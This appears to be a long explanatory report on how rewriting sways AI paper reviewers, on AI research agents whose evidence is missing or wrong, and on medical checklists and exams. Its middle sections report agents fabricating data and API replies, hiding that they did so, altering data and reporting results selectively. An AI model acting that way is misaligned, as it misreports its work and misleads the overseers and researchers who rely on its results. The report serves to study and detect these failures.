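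In the successful cases, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. This is the most worrying result, because soundness depends on the methods and evidence, which hadn't changed. If a clearer abstract had only helped the reviewer see why a method was sound, the presentation score should have risen at least as much. But the researchers measured these changes only among successes, where the overall rating had risen by definition, and a model that gives a higher overall rating may adjust the other scores to match.

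In one case from *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), editors changed only the presentation of a paper that tested five methods on two datasets. Its score rose to 6 out of 10, and the new AI review left out three of the six weaknesses listed in the original, although the edits had fixed none of them. The edited text described the datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the AI reviewer repeated that phrase when listing the paper's strengths.

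### Whether better writing deserves a better score

Some of these papers may really have improved. Clear writing saves readers time and helps them find mistakes, which is why review forms have a score for presentation.

Human reviewers also respond to how a paper is written. In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) had 30 economists each judge five papers by PhD students in their original form and five others after language editing. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022), the economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference.

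That is about the same as the 0.45 points in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, so the size of the AI reviewers' response doesn't show that they are easier to sway than people. The comparison is loose, though, because the economists spent less than eight minutes on each paper, according to Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024), and a quick reader has to rely more on the writing. The editing also went beyond language, since one editor reorganised the papers before the other polished the sentences.

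People also reward text merely for being longer. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022 in which 458 evaluators judged the quality of reviews, some of which had been lengthened without adding useful information. The evaluators rated the lengthened reviews higher. Human judgement is therefore an imperfect reference for deciding whether an AI reviewer has made a mistake.

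Some developers of rewriting systems treat higher AI scores as evidence of better papers. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revised papers in response to an AI reviewer, raising their average score from 5.37 to 6.53. A second AI reviewer also gave the revised papers higher scores, and the developers concluded that the papers had improved. But the 6.53 is the average for the best revision of each paper, which partly selects for luck. The second reviewer's scores are also weaker confirmation than they seem, because two AI reviewers can reward the same superficial features. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that abstracts optimised for one model often raised the scores from another as well, less frequently but by similar amounts.

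*APRES* (2026) describes a similar system but claims less for it. The paper points out that rewriting cannot change how well a method performs, and suggests that the system is better at fixing presentation than fundamental scientific flaws. That would be useful to authors, as long as nobody takes the higher score as evidence of better science.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with human reviewers on 898 papers and found that nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did. For GPT-5-mini, the difference was 20 percentage points. If AI reviewers were mainly rewarding clarity, one might also expect them to criticize papers that lack it. The finding therefore makes clarity a less likely explanation for the higher scores, though a reviewer's written criticisms don't necessarily determine the score.

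### Separating style from content

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, produced confident and cautious versions of 504 ICLR papers. All six AI reviewers they tested preferred the confident versions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% of the papers reached the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

But only two of the six reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the original text, while all six scored the cautious versions lower. The effect is therefore mostly a penalty for caution. The cautious versions also hedged unusually often, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. The rewriting model in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues also added hedging words, yet the scores rose, so hedging can't be the only factor that affects scores.

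Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident writing, but its scores for the original papers also agreed best with human reviewers' scores. By the researchers' measure, it agreed with human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other. A conference that tested AI reviewers only on ordinary submissions might therefore have chosen the one most swayed by confident writing.

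In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller and less regular effects. They made 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR papers, mostly by changing one of six aspects of the writing in a favourable or unfavourable direction. Five AI reviewers scored the rewrites. Favourable changes raised the overall rating by an average of 0.16 points, and unfavourable ones lowered it by 0.14. Changing the presentation of evidence had the largest average effects, +0.29 and −0.30.

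The results depended heavily on which models were used. Combining all six favourable changes raised scores by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to lower its score after GPT-5.5's rewrites, even those meant to make the paper look better. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered their ratings by an average of 1.36 points but didn't make them consistently less sensitive to the writing.

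Papers with low initial AI scores also tended to gain from a rewrite, and those with high scores tended to lose, often whether or not the rewrite was favourable. At least part of this is luck in the first score, which would fade in a second review even without a rewrite. Luck may also explain some of the gain in *LLM-REVal* (2025), where the average score of 35 human-written papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after revision, because all of these papers had failed an earlier round of review. Baumann and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their papers at random.

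The experiments differ in how well they kept the scientific content fixed:

| Experiment | What the researchers did to keep content fixed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues | Left the papers unchanged and revised only the justifications | How often the new justifications were accurate |
| Baumann and colleagues | Kept the figures and tables; read five rewrites | How much of the gain came from invented results |
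| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Changed only the abstract; a language model checked the versions meant to keep its meaning | Whether experts would rate the papers as equally good |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Measured similarity to the original text with software | Whether heavy hedging weakened the claims |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Checked citations, formulas and code with software | Whether changes to captions and tables altered the content |

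Hedging is difficult to assess because it can change what a paper claims. "Our method may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "our method reduces errors", and a reviewer can reasonably find it less important. But if the evidence supports only the weaker claim, penalising hedging encourages authors to overstate their results. To help prevent this, the NeurIPS checklist includes an assurance that reviewers will be instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations.

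Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Li, Zhang and colleagues had human experts rate both versions of a paper without knowing which was which. Li, Zhang and colleagues define an acceptable rewrite as one that leaves expert opinion roughly unchanged, but they assume their abstracts meet this condition. A blind comparison would show whether experts also preferred the rewritten versions, and whether they gave the same experiments a higher score for soundness.

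### When people still write the reviews

These experiments measured what AI reviewers do on their own. At most conferences, a person is still responsible for the review, even if they use a language model's help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. It compared reviews of the same 940 papers by people who were allowed to use language models and people who weren't. Permission to use the models made little difference to the scores and lengthened the reviews by only 199 characters on average.

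This is some reassurance that language models' preferences don't pass straight into human scores. But the experiment used ordinary submissions, and few authors are likely to have optimised theirs against an AI reviewer. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that a favourable AI review could still influence the people who make the final decision. The ICML experiment doesn't test that, because the reviewers wrote their own reviews rather than receiving a finished one with a score.

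## AI-generated research whose evidence is missing or wrong

The rewriting experiments mostly started from papers that reported actual research. A language model can also write a convincing paper about research that nobody did.

Review criteria mostly apply to the manuscript. A reviewer checks whether a paper compares its method with strong alternatives, reports error bars and tests each component separately. These used to be fairly good signs of careful work, because inventing a consistent set of results took effort and most people wouldn't do it. A language model can easily put "91.3 ± 0.4" in a table, and the number looks the same whether it came from five training runs or none.

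### Papers without experiments

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI reviewers respond to fabricated papers. The researchers had GPT-5 invent results on various AI topics, draw figures from them and write complete papers without running any experiments. They told it to use one of five kinds of manipulation, or all five together.

Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and the researchers averaged the scores. To set an acceptance threshold, they had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 brought the acceptance rate for these submissions as close as possible to the conference's own rate of 32%. The researchers also used a looser threshold of 6.67, because human reviewers had accepted an estimated half of the real submissions that scored at least that much. A paper's average drops from 7 to 6.67 if one of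 the three models scores it one point lower.

| Manipulation | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | Any reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
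| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The headline figure of 82% is the best result at the looser threshold. The 67% figure is easier to interpret because at that rate these invented papers passed about twice as often as real submissions.

The AI reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave the paper an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the manipulation. o4-mini did so in 50% to 100% of cases, but these percentages are based on only a handful of papers because it rarely raised concerns.

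Jiang and colleagues then mixed 50 invented papers with 50 real ones and told the three reviewer models to look for fabrication while reviewing. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers. The models correctly told invented papers from real ones 46% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better when detection was their only task, scoring 45% to 57%. In that test, o3 caught 98% of the invented papers but also flagged 84% of the real ones.

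No people reviewed these papers, so the experiment can't show how often human reviewers would accept them. The looser threshold can't show this either, because it is based on human decisions about real papers, and the same score may mean something different for an invented one. The AI reviewers also read each manuscript only once and had no code to run. Newer models might spot more inconsistencies, though the text may not contain any if the invented results are consistent. But GPT-5 never saw the reviewers' feedback, and a system that revised its papers in response would probably do even better, since rewording alone can raise a paper's score.

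### The AI Scientist

Most developers of AI research systems want the systems to run real experiments. The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It uses language models to propose ideas, write and run code, and write up the results.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a test of an AI system that writes research papers. In 2025, the system's developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would probably have been enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The developers then withdrew all three, as they had planned from the start.

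The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had that chance, at least one would have been accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The developers had also chosen the three from a larger set of outputs, partly by checking that the code ran and did what the paper proposed. They thought that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, called the papers "okay but not great" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. He estimated that each took up to 15 hours to produce and cost about $140.

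The reviewers may well have been right to accept the paper, because it described experiments that the system had run and reported a negative result, as the workshop wanted. The case is good evidence that AI systems can produce passable papers cheaply, but we can learn little from it about whether reviewers would notice missing evidence.

Lu and colleagues also report that the system's papers improve as the underlying language models do, but they measured this with an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript. That reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. When two human committees judged the same NeurIPS papers in 2021, one accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected. Part of the improvement could therefore be in how the papers look rather than in the research.

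An independent test of an earlier version was much less favourable. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the original system, using GPT-4o, to find ways for recommendation software to use less energy. The original system modifies a code template that a person must supply, whereas the version behind the workshop papers writes its own code from scratch.

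Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven each led to a manuscript, and four of the manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings of a new testing procedure, but it left the setting at 2 throughout and did not rerun the standard procedure for comparison. The results favored the new procedure, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design.

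The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although human reviewers had accepted five of the ten, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper was bad. The test was small, with one dataset and one template, and the system is now old.

Newer systems produce more papers and can get them into more selective venues. Intology's system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research, although people checked its results and dealt with the reviewers. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that a system called FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, at an average cost of $1,040 each.

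Newer systems also make errors that are harder to catch than numbers with no source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine research agents and found that most of their unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might report its accuracy on validation data as its accuracy on test data. A reviewer who searched the agent's files for the number would find it and might wrongly conclude that the claim was sound.

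### Checking the working files

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for flaws that don't show in the finished paper. They tested the newer version of The AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on a task they invented so that no model could have seen it before. The systems had to sort sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

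The preprint *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It got these scores by using only part of the data or generating its own, not by training on the test data. Its papers sometimes failed to mention that it had changed the data.

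Both systems also used test results to decide which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the order of their test scores. The AI Scientist never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but did so 49% of the time afterward. Choosing an experiment by its test score selects partly for luck, and a reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell how many others there were.

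The researchers then had a language model audit projects for five kinds of flaw: unsuitable benchmarks, training on test data, misused metrics, selection by test score and undisclosed changes to the data. Half of the projects contained a flaw. The model was right 53.7% of the time when given only the manuscript, and 81.5% when also given the code, logs and intermediate results.

Luo and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine how many flaws the auditor found with how many of its warnings were correct. These rose from 0.42 to 0.81. If *t* is the share of flawed projects that the auditor caught and *f* the share of clean ones that it wrongly flagged, then

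accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2

F1 = 2*t* / (1 + *t* + *f*)

Solving these two equations gives approximate rates for each kind of error:

| | Manuscript alone | With code, logs and other files |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects caught | 34% | 79% |
| Clean projects wrongly flagged | 26% | 16% |

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 AI-generated papers and 100 have one of these flaws. At these rates, an auditor with all the files would catch 79 of them and wrongly flag more than 140 clean papers, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. That is accurate enough to decide which papers a person should examine, but not to reject any.

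The jump in accuracy would probably be smaller at a conference. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant a case of training on test data, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. If they left the manuscript unchanged, nobody could have found the flaw by reading it. The preprint covers four kinds of flaw. Having the files raised accuracy by 25 and 35 points for the two kinds that needed planting, and by 15 and 17 points for the two that occurred naturally. The auditor also had detection rules written for each flaw, so it might miss a kind that nobody had described to it.

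### When honest completion is impossible

The planted flaws left accurate traces in the logs, but an agent under pressure to finish may not. Yang and colleagues built SciIntegrity-Bench to see what agents do when the only honest response is to report that the task can't be done. In one scenario, the agent has to analyse sensor readings, but the data file contains only column headings.

Seven models each attempted 33 such scenarios, for 231 runs in total. Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 15.6% of the runs. The share with problems rises to 34.2% if it includes results that were unreliable for other reasons, including some where the agent admitted what it had done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one scenario, GPT-5.2 in two and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. Problems were most common when a required tool or the data were missing. No model looked at test data improperly or reported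 only its favourable metrics, which suggests that models have learned some rules of good research much better than others.

Given the empty sensor file, Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It calculated average vibration and temperature, named machines that didn't exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

The standard prompt forbade agents to stop or report failure. Yang and colleagues repeated the missing-data scenarios with and without this instruction:

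| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invented data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
| Agent invented data and hid it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

Removing the pressure made agents much more honest about inventing data, but they were almost as likely to do it. Yang and colleagues write that every model invented data in all three missing-data scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the 57% rate in their own repeated runs. As with the altered coding tests in ImpossibleBench, agents can't succeed honestly in these scenarios, so the rates don't apply to ordinary research.

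### Which records would help, and who could fake them

To check a single number in a results table, a reviewer has to trace it to a particular run, then to the code, settings and data behind that run. To detect selective reporting, they also need the failed and discarded runs, and preferably a plan written before the experiments. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that keeps most of these records. It saves its plans before each experiment, links every claim to its evidence and supplies a program that regenerates the reported numbers without AI.

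Somebody has to compare the records with the paper, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that logging software doesn't force anyone to do this. Software can do some of the comparison. A system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) reads and runs an agent's code to see whether it matches the paper, and a program in *Beyond fabrication* traces reported numbers to their sources. When this program certified a number, it was nearly always right. But most of the numbers it couldn't certify also had a traceable source, so a failed check justifies looking further but doesn't prove an error.

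Reviewers may also have little reason to check the evidence carefully. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model how a shortage of reviewing time can make itself worse. Quick assessment rewards authors who write for quick reviewers, and these authors' extra submissions leave even less time for careful checks. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding reviewers for such checks. The model uses illustrative numbers, so it describes a risk and doesn't predict what will happen at any real conference.

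Agents can also invent records. In another SciIntegrity-Bench scenario, Qwen had to analyse text through Anthropic's online service but had no access key. It made up a reply from the service, with a realistic message ID and usage figures, and wrote its report as if the call had worked. In the empty-file case, the script that generated the fake readings looked like an ordinary data-cleaning program.

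One partial defence is a log that the agent can't edit. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that adds a line to a log for every action. Each line includes a fingerprint of each file involved, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. The entries form a chain, so altering an old one breaks the links after it. But someone who controls the whole computer could rebuild the chain unless an outsider, such as a conference, already held a copy of the latest fingerprint.

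Fingerprints also can't show that a file's contents were genuine when the agent created it. Even a perfect log of the sensor case would record only that a script wrote 2,400 rows and that no program read any from the original file. A reviewer would still have to notice this and understand what it meant.

Records that someone else keeps are harder to fake. Anthropic's usage data would show that Qwen never called its service, and a reviewer who downloads a public dataset and reruns the code doesn't need to trust the agent's copy of the data. Laboratory work is harder to check because rerunning the analysis only repeats the calculations on the measurements the agent supplied. A reviewer who doubts those measurements needs the instrument's records or another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

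## Examinations and checklists in medicine and other professions

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that no sponges are missing. Researchers have compared hospitals' reported use of such checklists with patient outcomes, so surgery offers a human precedent for work that passes fixed criteria.

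*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Each hospital had a local project leader and a full-time data collector. The lead investigators also told each hospital where its existing practice was weak and visited to help with training.

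Deaths and complications both fell sharply after hospitals introduced the checklist, but it isn't obvious why. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. At one hospital, the share of patients needing antibiotics who were given them correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which looks like a direct effect of the checklist. Another hospital took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after introducing the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

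The new team briefings may have helped at the second hospital, but the researchers couldn't measure how well teams carried them out. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The results held up when Haynes and colleagues allowed for whether an observer was in the room, but this is only partly reassuring because the teams knew about the study either way.

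### Ontario's near-complete compliance

In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. From mid-2010, hospitals across the province reported using one in at least 98% of operations.

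| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The best estimate is a 9% fall in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 more patients survived in the second period than would have at the old rate. But the interval excludes anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

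In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the eight-hospital study, debate the evidence with David Urbach and Justin Dimick. Haynes and Gawande point out that most of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, which rarely kill anyone. This probably explains little, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients also fell by about 8% in relative terms, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

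### Why the results differed

The simplest explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. According to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote in an editorial that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams weren't really using it. He couldn't prove this because nobody had observed the operations, but compliance records can be badly wrong. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) describes an institution elsewhere whose records showed 100% compliance, while observers watching the operations found 3.5%.

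The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since an observer might fail a team for one skipped item, while the record needs only a tick. Still, in the eight-hospital study, which had a full-time data collector at every site, only 57% of patients received all six measured steps. This makes Ontario's 98% hard to believe as a measure of how often teams did everything on the list.

Haynes and Gawande put more weight on training. Ontario didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational programme. Scotland supported its hospitals more carefully, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%, with no similar change among patients who didn't have operations. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a training programme built around the checklist.

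Urbach and Dimick think the original effect was exaggerated. The eight-hospital study had no control group, and they find it implausible that confirming a few routine steps could halve deaths when modern hospitals already required most of those steps. There was no effect on mortality across South Carolina as a whole, so the 22% reduction may mainly reflect the fact that well-run hospitals finish training programmes. Haynes and Gawande largely concede the point about selection, but reply that even motivated teams need tools.

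Results from a Dutch hospital show how misleading such comparisons can be. After it introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed every item and rose by 57% among those whose teams didn't. The increase probably occurred because teams skipped the checklist in emergencies, when patients were already in greater danger, rather than because unfinished checklists caused that many deaths.

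One randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and its analysis left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist. A modest benefit when teams use the checklist properly therefore seems more likely than a halving of deaths or no benefit. The checklist can be a useful reminder even if completion rates are a poor measure of safety. Ontario published these rates, which gave hospitals a reason to raise them whether or not their practice changed.

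### Yes/no forms for medical AI

The Coalition for Health AI, a US group whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has written checklists for medical AI. An organisation uses them to assess its own system by answering yes-or-no questions about how it built, tested and monitors the system.

Suppose a form asks whether the developer has tested the system on patients like those it will be used for. A "yes" shows that somebody considered the question and was willing to put the answer on record. This is somewhat useful, because the question may prompt a developer to run a test, and a hospital can hold the developer to the answer later. But the developer could answer "yes" after testing on 50 patients or 50,000, and whether the system misses 5% of cancers or 40%. The answer may also become outdated when the developer updates the software.

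How much a "yes" should reassure a hospital depends on how often developers say "yes" when they shouldn't. Imagine that 80 of 100 developers have tested their systems properly and all 80 answer "yes". If 18 of the other 20 also answer "yes", the chance that a developer with a "yes" did the testing is

80 / (80 + 18) = 82%,

barely better than the 80% the hospital could have assumed without a form. If the hospital asks for the test reports and this exposes 15 of the 18, the chance rises to 80/83, or 96%. Most of the benefit comes from the request for evidence. A "no" is much more informative than a "yes", since few developers would falsely deny having tested their product.

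As in Brown's operating rooms, a false answer needn't be a lie. A developer may sincerely count a small test on old data as "testing", while the hospital takes the word to mean a trial on its own wards. A form that required the number of patients, the error rates and the name of whoever ran the test would make this misunderstanding less likely.

### Altered examination questions

Examinations are harder than checklists to satisfy superficially, but models do very well on them. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of the questions on Japan's national medical examination. A language model can reach such a score without having examined a patient, whereas a person who does so also has years of supervised practice, so the licensing authority can treat the person's score as one piece of evidence among several.

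*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reason through medical exam questions or recognise familiar answers. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing examination, and replaced the correct choice with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. A model that works out the original answer should notice that it is missing and choose "None of the other answers".

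All six models did worse. The two designed to reason at length before answering were DeepSeek-R1, which dropped the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, which dropped from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B dropped the most, from 55 to 29. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) had drops of 18, 23 and 25, but the article's text and table differ on which drop belongs to which model. The published confidence intervals also seem to come from a different version of the test, because every limit is a multiple of 1/74 rather than 1/68. The drops themselves match the table's counts of correct answers.

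The experiment is good evidence that scores depend on the familiar format, but weaker evidence that the models don't reason. A candidate who chooses "None of the other answers" has to be confident that every other option is wrong. People who take examinations learn to pick the best option available, so they might lose marks on these questions too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any people.

In a follow-up from November 2026, *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested newer models on far more questions. They gave 14 models multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks, then removed the answer choices where possible and asked the models to answer in their own words. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two largest drops were in the MedGemma models, which Google had specialised for medicine. When the choices were included, the larger MedGemma had outscored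 two much bigger general models.

Part of this drop probably comes from good answers that were marked wrong. Without the list of options, a question such as "which of these drugs is safest?" may have several good answers, but the grader, another language model, accepted only those equivalent to the official one. Still, doctors don't get a list of four diagnoses, so the lower figure is a better measure of the ability a clinic would need.

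Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorised questions by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of them before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorising particular questions doesn't seem to explain the high scores. The answer choices appear to matter much more. A model can use them to narrow down the possibilities even in a question it has never seen.

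Cancer doctors have to know the treatment guidelines and also recognise when a patient's case calls for something else. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), the model GLM-5 ranked third on the guideline benchmark but ninth on individual cases. A hospital that chose a model by its guideline score could easily buy one that handles individual cases worse than its competitors.

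### What happens when people use the models

Examination questions also come with the relevant facts already selected. Bean and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply those facts themselves. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and 1,298 people in Britain had to say what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

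The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. A Reuters story, Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), reports the results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. An examination that tested the models alone and asked only for the diagnosis would not have revealed this. The second row shows a weakness in the models themselves, because a patient who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have taken the right action only 56% of the time.

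About half of the conversations that went wrong seemed to do so because users had left out important information, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. One participant reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones. Two others described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain. The one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was advised to go to hospital, while the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache was advised to lie down in a dark room.

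Another problem was that the models' replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, as the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains, and participants couldn't tell which to follow. A correct diagnosis somewhere in a reply was therefore not enough to guide them.

Andrew Bean, who led the study, argues that a chatbot should ask for missing details, as a doctor does. A test that begins with a complete description skips most of that work. Doctors learn a great deal by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

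The exact figures are out of date because all three models are old. OpenAI told reporters that its current models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the study. Participants were also acting out invented illnesses, whereas a real patient with stomach pain would know where it hurts. Both points suggest that the gap may now be smaller, but researchers can't tell by how much from a higher examination score. They would have to repeat the experiment with people and current models.

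### When the format makes good advice look bad

A fixed test can also be too harsh. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The study required the service to pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The 51.6% came from 64 responses to 16 versions each of only four cases, two of severe asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes.

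In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the answer format affected models' triage recommendations. On their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 attempts in the first format and all 25 in the second. The two Claude models answered correctly in every attempt in both formats.

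This looks like a clear case against the letters, but the pattern reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original study's own cases. On the four emergencies, the models' advice counted as not urgent enough in:

- 17% of responses with the original wording and format;
- 50% with a patient-style message and a free answer;
- 21% with the same patient-style message and a single letter.

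In all the free answers that failed, the model had advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no category between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and the graders chose the less urgent one. A doctor could reasonably disagree with that choice. But someone with a severe asthma attack may not be safe waiting until the afternoon, so the scale doesn't account for all the failures.

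Many free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if they had some further sign, such as a particular reading on a home meter. In a real conversation the patient could check and reply, but the test ended after one message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how graders classified it. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results cast doubt on the 51.6% as a general figure but don't show that the service is safe.

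### From rubric scores to finished jobs

In other professions too, a system can meet most of the criteria for a job and still produce something a client can't use. Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks, for instance, has an average of 71 requirements per task. Suppose a model meets each requirement 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its average score is 97%, but the chance that it meets all 71 is

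0.97⁷¹ ≈ 12%.

If the model improves to 99% per requirement, its score rises by only two points, but its chance of a flawless result rises to 49%. A rubric score near the top of its range can therefore hide both a low rate of flawless results and rapid improvement in that rate. Real errors tend to cluster, because one misreading of the brief causes many requirements to fail at once, so flawless results are more common than this calculation suggests for the same average score. Clients may also overlook small faults.

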